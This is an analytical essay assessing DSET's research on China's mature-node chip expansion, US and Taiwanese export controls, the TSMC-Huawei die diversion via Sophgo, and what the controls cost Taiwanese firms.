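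In a February 2025 essay discussed by the Jamestown Foundation, Peking University scholar He Pengyu argues that China should treat older chips as strategic assets. But Jamestown notes that He Pengyu is not prominent in chip policy, and a scholar's advice is weak evidence of what the government has already decided.

Ho's explanation fits the evidence better. Rival cities would build duplicate fabs even without a plan from Beijing, and Beijing probably wouldn't be trying to consolidate the industry if it were happy with the duplication. Taiwanese foundries lose the same orders whichever explanation is right, but the cause affects what other governments should do. If Beijing also wants less overcapacity, it has some reason to negotiate over it.

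### Checking the 47% forecast

DSET relies on TrendForce's forecast that China's share of mature-node chips will rise from 34% to 47% by 2027, overtaking Taiwan's. Chang dated the 34% figure to 2023, according to Focus Taiwan, but Chiang dates it to 2024. The later date is probably right, since OODAloop's *Taiwan's legacy chip industry contemplates future as China eats into share* also gives 2024 in its summary of TrendForce's report. The summary describes the figures as shares of manufacturing capacity. Focus Taiwan and Chiang both call them market shares, which is misleading because a fab can have capacity that nobody pays for.

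Moving the starting year to 2024 raises the annual gain China needs from 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The estimate for 2026 barely changes, and China should already be ahead of Taiwan with either starting year.

TrendForce's earlier forecasts for 2027 were much lower. Fortune (2024) reported one of 33% in July 2024, which is less than the share TrendForce later gave for 2024, and another forecast was 39%. TrendForce probably raised its forecasts as Chinese fabs expanded faster than it had expected. Different definitions could also explain some of the gap, since Fortune's figure covers mainland Chinese firms, while a count of all fabs in China would include foreign ones, such as TSMC's in Nanjing.

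If the world's mature capacity grew from 100 units in 2024 to 125 in 2027, China would have to go from 34 units to almost 59 to reach the forecast 47% share, which is nearly the whole increase. That could happen only if other countries added very little capacity or closed old lines to offset what they added. Some closures are under way. TSMC and Samsung said in February 2026 that they would cut back or shut some lines that use 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size.

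*The Great Siege* also includes a milder projection that Chinese firms may account for nearly half of the world's *new* mature capacity within the next decade. The 47% projection is for all capacity, old and new. If China built only half of each year's new capacity and no old fabs closed, world capacity would have to grow more than fivefold before China's total share reached 47%. Both projections can be right only if China builds far more than half of the new capacity in the next few years, or if they measure different things.

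More recent data do not settle the matter. The industry association SEMI expects Chinese firms to have about 22% of the world's 8-inch capacity in 2026, but this excludes 12-inch fabs, where they are expanding fastest. SMIC took 5.4% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). But revenue figures cover every node, and TSMC's expensive advanced chips dominate them. DSET could help by publishing TrendForce's current capacity estimates next to the old forecast.

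### Is there too much mature capacity?

In *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a 2024 paper for the French institute IFRI, Arrian Ebrahimi calls fears of overcapacity unfounded. He found that 80% of Chinese mature-node sales go to the domestic market. Chinese chipmakers also spent less than the global average on manufacturing capacity and more on research, which suggests that they prioritized catching up technologically over expanding capacity.

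Another objection is that a solar panel maker can sell a surplus cheaply to almost anyone, whereas a foundry makes chips to a particular customer's design. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Chinese companies would find it difficult to flood the market. A related text on SemiWiki adds that total capacity at a node cannot show whether there is too much of any specific type of chip, because fabs specialise. But the same text attributes only about 60% of China's mature capacity in 2023 to foundries. The rest belonged to IDMs, which have been more prone to overproduction.

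The American chip industry's trade association takes the opposite view. SIA (2025) told the US Trade Representative that China had taken a similar approach in steel, solar panels, electric vehicles, batteries and displays, leading to excess capacity and dumping. SIA's members compete with Chinese firms, so they have an interest in this argument, but many also sell to China and could suffer from a trade war.

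DSET has a good reply to Ebrahimi's 80% figure. Foreign foundries can lose business even if China exports no chips, as Powerchip did when it lost its Chinese display customers. Chinese firms can also export chips inside cars, appliances and drones, and Chiang's warning covers cheap products as well as cheap chips.

The market in 2026 is a bigger problem for DSET's argument. Chang wrote in November 2025 that China's expansion had trapped international markets in a cycle of falling prices and oversupply. Within months, mature chips were in short supply. Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, mostly from Chinese customers (Hsiao, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, 2026). TrendForce expects price rises to last into 2027 because AI components are crowding out other products and large producers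 are cutting output (Yicai, *集邦咨询：AI零部件产能排挤、大厂减产加剧*, 2026). VIS likewise expects shortages through 2027 (Chen, *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*, 2026). Part of the new demand comes from AI packaging, which uses older processes to make silicon interposers, the finely wired layers that connect processors to memory (Liang, *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, 2026).

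High prices are evidence against a flood of cheap chips, but dependence is still a concern because Nexchip overtook VIS during the boom and Chinese foundries are taking over business that TSMC and Samsung no longer want. The glut could return if AI demand weakens after the new fabs open. *China's tech self-sufficiency drive keeps overcapacity in place* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Roy Chun Lee, a Taiwanese trade economist, expects China to keep adding to its industrial overcapacity and exporting the surplus because of its pursuit of self-sufficiency.

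### What DSET wants allies to do

*Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom* recommends that non-Chinese firms plan capacity and do research together, while their governments restrict Chinese imports and support specialised processes. Ho wants the United States, Europe, Taiwan, South Korea and others to put this into a sectoral agreement. Members would trade freely along the chip supply chain and agree on tariffs and limits on outbound investment. They would also coordinate who builds what to avoid, for example, all building fabs for the same display chips.

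Ho also wants precise export controls on the raw materials for mature chips. Chiang proposes controls on laser light sources and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. He also wants Washington to set up a system for tracking dependence on Chinese chips and to phase those chips out of defence and surveillance equipment. Chang proposes incentives for production in allied countries across the region.

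Tracking is the easiest of these to defend. The US Commerce Department surveyed American industry in 2024 and found that companies using mature chips had limited knowledge of where the chips came from, according to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. A government has to find the chips before it can phase them out, and a tariff on chips imported on their own would miss those that arrive inside finished goods.

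Joint capacity planning would be much harder. Competition law normally bars rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, so governments would have to grant exemptions, and customers could pay more. Taiwan's mature-node foundries would gain from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to look for support for this proposal from outside Taiwan.

Material controls would depend heavily on Japan, whose companies lead the world in photoresists. Those companies would lose Chinese sales, and Beijing could retaliate with its own controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths. Duchâtel largely shares Chang's view of the problem, but he wrote in 2025 that coordinated trade defence among the main chip-producing countries seemed out of reach.

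### The tariffs on Taiwanese chips

In April 2025 the United States opened a Section 232 investigation into semiconductor imports, as Peng recounts in *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*. Chang argued that the investigation was unlikely to curb China's expansion and could make the situation worse. Taiwan is the largest alternative to China for mature chips, so a tariff that raised the price of Taiwanese chips would weaken the firms best placed to replace Chinese suppliers. How much this would help China depends on the rates. Chinese chips had faced a 50% American tariff since January 2025, so a moderate duty on Taiwanese chips would have narrowed Taiwan's advantage without eliminating it.

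The tariff President Trump imposed in January 2026 was much narrower than Taiwan had feared. It put 25% on a small group of advanced chips, with broad exemptions. The US-Taiwan trade agreement exempts firms that build in the United States, which helps TSMC more than it helps VIS or Powerchip. Those two have no US fabs and compete more directly with China.

The US Trade Representative had a separate case against Chinese mature-node chips, for which SIA wrote its submission. In December 2025 it found that China's practices were unfair and harmed American commerce, but it set the new tariff at zero until June 2027, postponing one of the import restrictions DSET had wanted.

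### Who has checked DSET's findings?

The press mostly repeated the two reports. Focus Taiwan's story of 22 July 2025 consisted of quotations from them and remarks by Chang and Ho. Taiwan's Overseas Community Affairs Council, a government body, republished it, and the Taipei Times printed a nearly identical version. A Taipei Times commentary then endorsed DSET's advice and connected it to President Lai's plan for a "non-red" supply chain, one without China. None of these articles quoted an outside expert or questioned the 47% forecast.

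Two of the foreign institutes that carried the argument published essays by DSET's own staff. Institut Montaigne published Chang's essay, which cites both reports, and Duchâtel's introduction adopted the term "pseudo-IDM" from it. China Observers published an essay by Chiang. These invitations show that European specialists take DSET seriously, but they do not independently confirm its argument. Jamestown also cites DSET without testing the pseudo-IDM model.

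Researchers could test DSET's model with the Big Fund's investment records. If the model is right, the third phase should have put a larger share of its money into a few firms than the first two did, with less local co-investment. Those firms should also be buying more from one another, even when another Chinese supplier is cheaper.

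## AI chips, export controls and security of supply

DSET's researchers expect export controls to do little against China's mature-node chips, except for controls on a few key materials, but they think controls on advanced chips work. Chiang writes in his China Observers essay that democracies should keep refining and enforcing them "given their proven impact". He and his colleagues also see Taiwan as a weak point in the controls, because Taiwanese law did not control exports of AI chips and Taiwanese companies helped China in ways that no government regulated.

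### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its main power over chips made abroad is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a Taiwanese chip if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or technology. TSMC relies on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so the rule can cover practically all its advanced chips.

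That alone does not restrict a sale. The exporter needs a US licence if the chip is going to a restricted buyer such as Huawei, or if it exceeds set performance limits and is going to China. A Taiwanese company may then need US permission to sell a Taiwanese chip that never passes through the United States.

Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* describes the foreign direct product rule as covering products that use a certain amount of American technology. That description is closer to the separate *de minimis* rule, which measures the value of American content in a foreign product. The foreign direct product rule concerns the manufacturing process, so it can cover a chip with no American parts.

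TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020 to comply with US rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued three more rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and October 2023, according to the US Government Accountability Office. These rules applied to all of China, not only to named companies.

### The TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights reported finding a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC notified the Taiwanese and US governments. The Taipei Times reported that TSMC then halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied wrongdoing.

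Chiang discusses the case in his chapter of *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (2026), edited by Chen and Swanström and published by the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm. He cites reports that Huawei obtained more than two million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC through a covert network. He calls this one of the most serious setbacks for American efforts to control China's access to AI chips.

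Chiang's account is generous to TSMC. He says the company "proactively flagged" Sophgo, but the Taipei Times reported that TSMC notified the governments after it learned of TechInsights' discovery. He also says TSMC could legally supply Sophgo because Sophgo was not on the Entity List, Washington's list of restricted foreign buyers. But by then the performance limits applied to every Chinese customer, so the legality of the sales also depended on what the chips could do and what TSMC knew about them. Chiang is right about the larger weakness, that a list of names cannot stop a buyer that uses another company as a front.

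DSET had studied the network around Sophgo before the scandal. In August 2024 it published Chiang's report on Bitmain, the Chinese maker of cryptocurrency mining machines that Sophgo's AI business grew out of. The report covered Sophgo's AI tools for censoring online content, according to SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion*. Chiang calls Bitmain's method "remote poaching" and describes it in *Unveiling the Remote-Poaching Model* (The Diplomat, 2024). Engineers in Taiwan designed AI chips for Bitmain, arranged production at TSMC and oversaw packaging and testing, all without moving to China.

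The arrangement avoided Taiwan's screening of both inbound and outbound investment. Most of the money stayed in China, in a Bitmain spin-off called Beijing Jingshi, so it did not count as Chinese investment in Taiwan. The engineers held their shares in Beijing Jingshi through a Hong Kong company with the minimum legal capital, far below Taiwan's threshold for reviewing outbound investment. Investigators eventually stopped Bitmain by raiding its operations in Taiwan, where Chinese companies need approval to do business.

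This was good detective work from public records, but it did not predict what happened with Huawei. Chiang's Diplomat essay, published a month before TechInsights' finding, does not mention Sophgo and treats Bitmain's orders at TSMC as outside American controls. Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* reports that he has since urged caution about Bitdeer, another company with roots in Bitmain, but said it was unclear whether Bitdeer had violated any controls.

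Washington responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) links to the diversion. According to the House Select Committee on China, foundries need a licence to sell advanced chips to any customer that isn't on a vetted list. This deals with front companies better than a blacklist does, because a new company starts out restricted. In November 2026 BIS made it harder for foundries and packaging firms to avoid the licence requirement when the chip's designer is in a restricted country.

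### The gaps in Taiwan's own law

Chang and Chiang had called for reform before the Huawei case. In The Diplomat's *From Tsai to Lai* (2024), they wrote that President Tsai's government had failed to build a robust export control regime or update its investment screening. It had mostly increased the penalties for economic espionage, which suited companies that wanted to protect their trade secrets. DSET deserves credit for its researchers' criticism of the government that had founded the institute eight months earlier. They urged Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te, to create a proper legal framework for economic security, seek allies' help against Chinese economic coercion, and play a more active part in negotiations over where chips are made.

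Taiwan controls exports under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. The economics ministry revises its lists of controlled goods each year to match international arrangements, an official told the Taipei Times. It also keeps a list of foreign entities that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply. In June 2025 the ministry added 601 entities to that list, including Huawei and SMIC, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR (2025).

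Press accounts differ on what the permit covers. The Taipei Times said companies need approval to ship "anything" to a listed entity. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) said the requirement applies to controlled items. MLex is probably right, because it was summarizing the ministry's statement.

In December 2024, Chiang and his DSET colleague Wang Tsai-yi reported that Taiwanese companies had provided cleanroom construction, chemicals and waste management for Huawei-linked plants in China. Bloomberg had reported similar work in 2023. If the permit covers only controlled items, much of this business may still be legal. Many of the suppliers have also moved operations to China, and goods they make there never cross Taiwan's border. Taiwan would have to regulate them through its outbound investment rules, which Chiang says do not cover many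 such firms.

AI chips are the bigger gap. Chiang's chapter appeared in March 2026, but its latest source is from May 2025, before Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC. Even so, his complaint that Taiwan did not control AI chips was still valid in November 2026. Taiwan's public broadcaster reported that, for shipments to China in general, Taiwan controlled only 12 categories of wafer-making equipment and no chips (許, 2026, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*). Selling restricted Nvidia servers to a Chinese company could therefore break American law without being a crime in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*). Taiwanese prosecutors have still indicted eight people over the diversion of Super Micro AI servers to China, presumably for other offences.

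Taiwan's government now plans to close this gap. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, Taiwan agreed to align its export controls more closely with American ones, and the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In October, the economics minister said some of Taiwan's controls would match American ones because of the agreement. Smugglers of AI servers and advanced chips would face up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The ministry was still drafting the controls in early December, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

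Legislators have proposed a new article in the trade act that would impose heavier penalties, confiscate profits and ban routing goods through third countries. A law professor at their November hearing replied that the ministry could expand its existing lists instead. That would be quicker and would let the ministry revise the lists as chips improve, but a later government could reverse it more easily.

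The reform follows DSET's advice, but the minister's explanation suggests that the trade agreement was a bigger reason for it. DSET also wants Taiwan to use its own judgement instead of copying every American listing. Chiang's chapter proposes a system in which the government and companies alert each other to risky customers. This system might have caught Sophgo, whose links to Bitmain were public, whereas copying the Entity List would not have.

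### Have the controls slowed China?

Chiang's main evidence is China's small share of advanced manufacturing. He cites TrendForce, which estimated that China had 6% of the world's capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below in 2023 and forecast that it would have 8% in 2027. That gain of two percentage points is much smaller than the 13 points TrendForce expects China to gain in mature nodes, where controls are weak.

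The comparison supports DSET, but less strongly than it seems. Advanced chips are much harder to make, so China would probably have progressed more slowly on them even without controls. A small increase in share can also mean a large increase in capacity. If the world's advanced capacity grew by half between 2023 and 2027, China would have to double its own capacity to go from 6% to 8%.

As further evidence, Chiang says SMIC's yields at its most advanced nodes are about a third of TSMC's. He does not name a source for this estimate or say which chips he is comparing. If a wafer cost both companies the same, each working chip would cost SMIC about three times as much. Beijing can cover the extra cost with subsidies, but SMIC would still need about three times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

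The low yields stem from the light SMIC uses to print its chips. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print very fine patterns in one exposure. Export controls keep these machines from China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. One DUV exposure cannot print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip, so SMIC has to split the pattern for each of these layers into two or more coarser ones and print them in turn, usually with extra etching and film deposition in between.

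Each exposure can add dust or other defects and has to line up precisely with the one before it, so the risks multiply. If every exposure ruins 1% of the remaining chips, 82% still work after 20 layers with one exposure each. If each layer needs four exposures, only 45% still work.

Repeated exposures cannot fully explain SMIC's low yields, because TSMC also used DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and produced them profitably in large numbers. SMIC has had less experience and less access to foreign tools and support, so its yields at 7 nanometres could improve a good deal without EUV. At 5 nanometres and below, the extra exposures become a more serious obstacle.

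### The case that controls backfire

Critics argue that controls speed up the development they are supposed to prevent. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and the revenue pays for better Chinese chips. Chiang responds that in the Bitmain case Taiwan was exporting engineering help as well as chips, so stopping it took away something Chinese designers were learning from. This is a good argument for restricting joint design work, but it does not answer the objection about finished chips, from which buyers learn much less.

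China's progress in AI models is also weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because it doesn't show that China can make enough good chips. CSIS (2025) found that Chinese AI remained competitive with American AI, but noted that DeepSeek had reportedly trained a leading model on Nvidia chips stockpiled before October 2022. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allowed, according to Epoch AI.

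The output of Chinese AI chips would be a better test. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies, so the two million dies Huawei reportedly got from TSMC would last five years at that rate, ignoring losses in packaging. Some apparent Chinese substitution thus relied on dies made in Taiwan. But Kessler had an interest in presenting the controls as effective, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) still judged in August 2026 that export controls had constrained Chinese AI development.

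American policy has moved partway towards the critics' position. Washington now lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, though not the much more powerful B300. A January 2026 licensing rule and that month's 25% chip tariff appear to cover the same chips, and importers get no refund if they later export them, as Gibson Dunn (2026) explains. The US government therefore collects a quarter of the value of chips that enter the country on their way to China. If the substitution argument is right, H200 sales should take business from Huawei, unless Beijing keeps steering buyers towards domestic chips.

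At the same time, Washington has tightened other controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in November, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for American-owned companies. This fits DSET's call to refine and enforce the controls better than the H200 sales do.

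Marc Hijink, a Dutch journalist who wrote a book about the toolmaker ASML, warned at DSET's September 2026 forum of a similar problem with controls on chipmaking tools. When foreign suppliers leave, Chinese toolmakers gain customers whose fabs they can use to improve their machines. The risk is greatest in etching and film deposition, where Chinese firms already sell to local fabs, and lower in advanced lithography, where they are much further behind. Beijing's plan to merge its toolmakers suggests it sees the opportunity. Chiang's evidence on SMIC's yields does not address this risk, because a control can hold SMIC back today and still help its Chinese suppliers over the next decade.

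### What the controls cost Taiwanese firms

For several years the controls cost Taiwan's chip industry little. TSMC had more orders than it could fill, so it could replace its Chinese customers. Taiwan's chip exports to China grew after the first restrictions, partly because Chinese buyers were stockpiling. The Global Taiwan Institute concluded in 2025 that alignment with Washington had not imposed major financial costs on Taiwanese firms. Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC also had little effect on companies, because they had already pulled back from dealing with them, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025).

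The newer rules affect more companies. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, has paused some orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for export licences. The region accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business, though the company says overall demand has not fallen. TSMC's plant in Nanjing has also lost its standing permission to receive American equipment. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, the US government revoked such permissions for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China at the end of 2025, so their suppliers need licences again.

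The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made the island's stock market the world's fifth largest. Beijing could also retaliate. In April 2026 China introduced rules for punishing those who comply with foreign sanctions against it. Researchers at the Chung-hua Institution for Economic Research warn that China could prosecute Taiwanese engineers who live there or bar them from leaving. Chips and electronic components make up more than 80% of what Taiwan sells to China, so the companies subject to Taipei's new controls often have the most to lose there.
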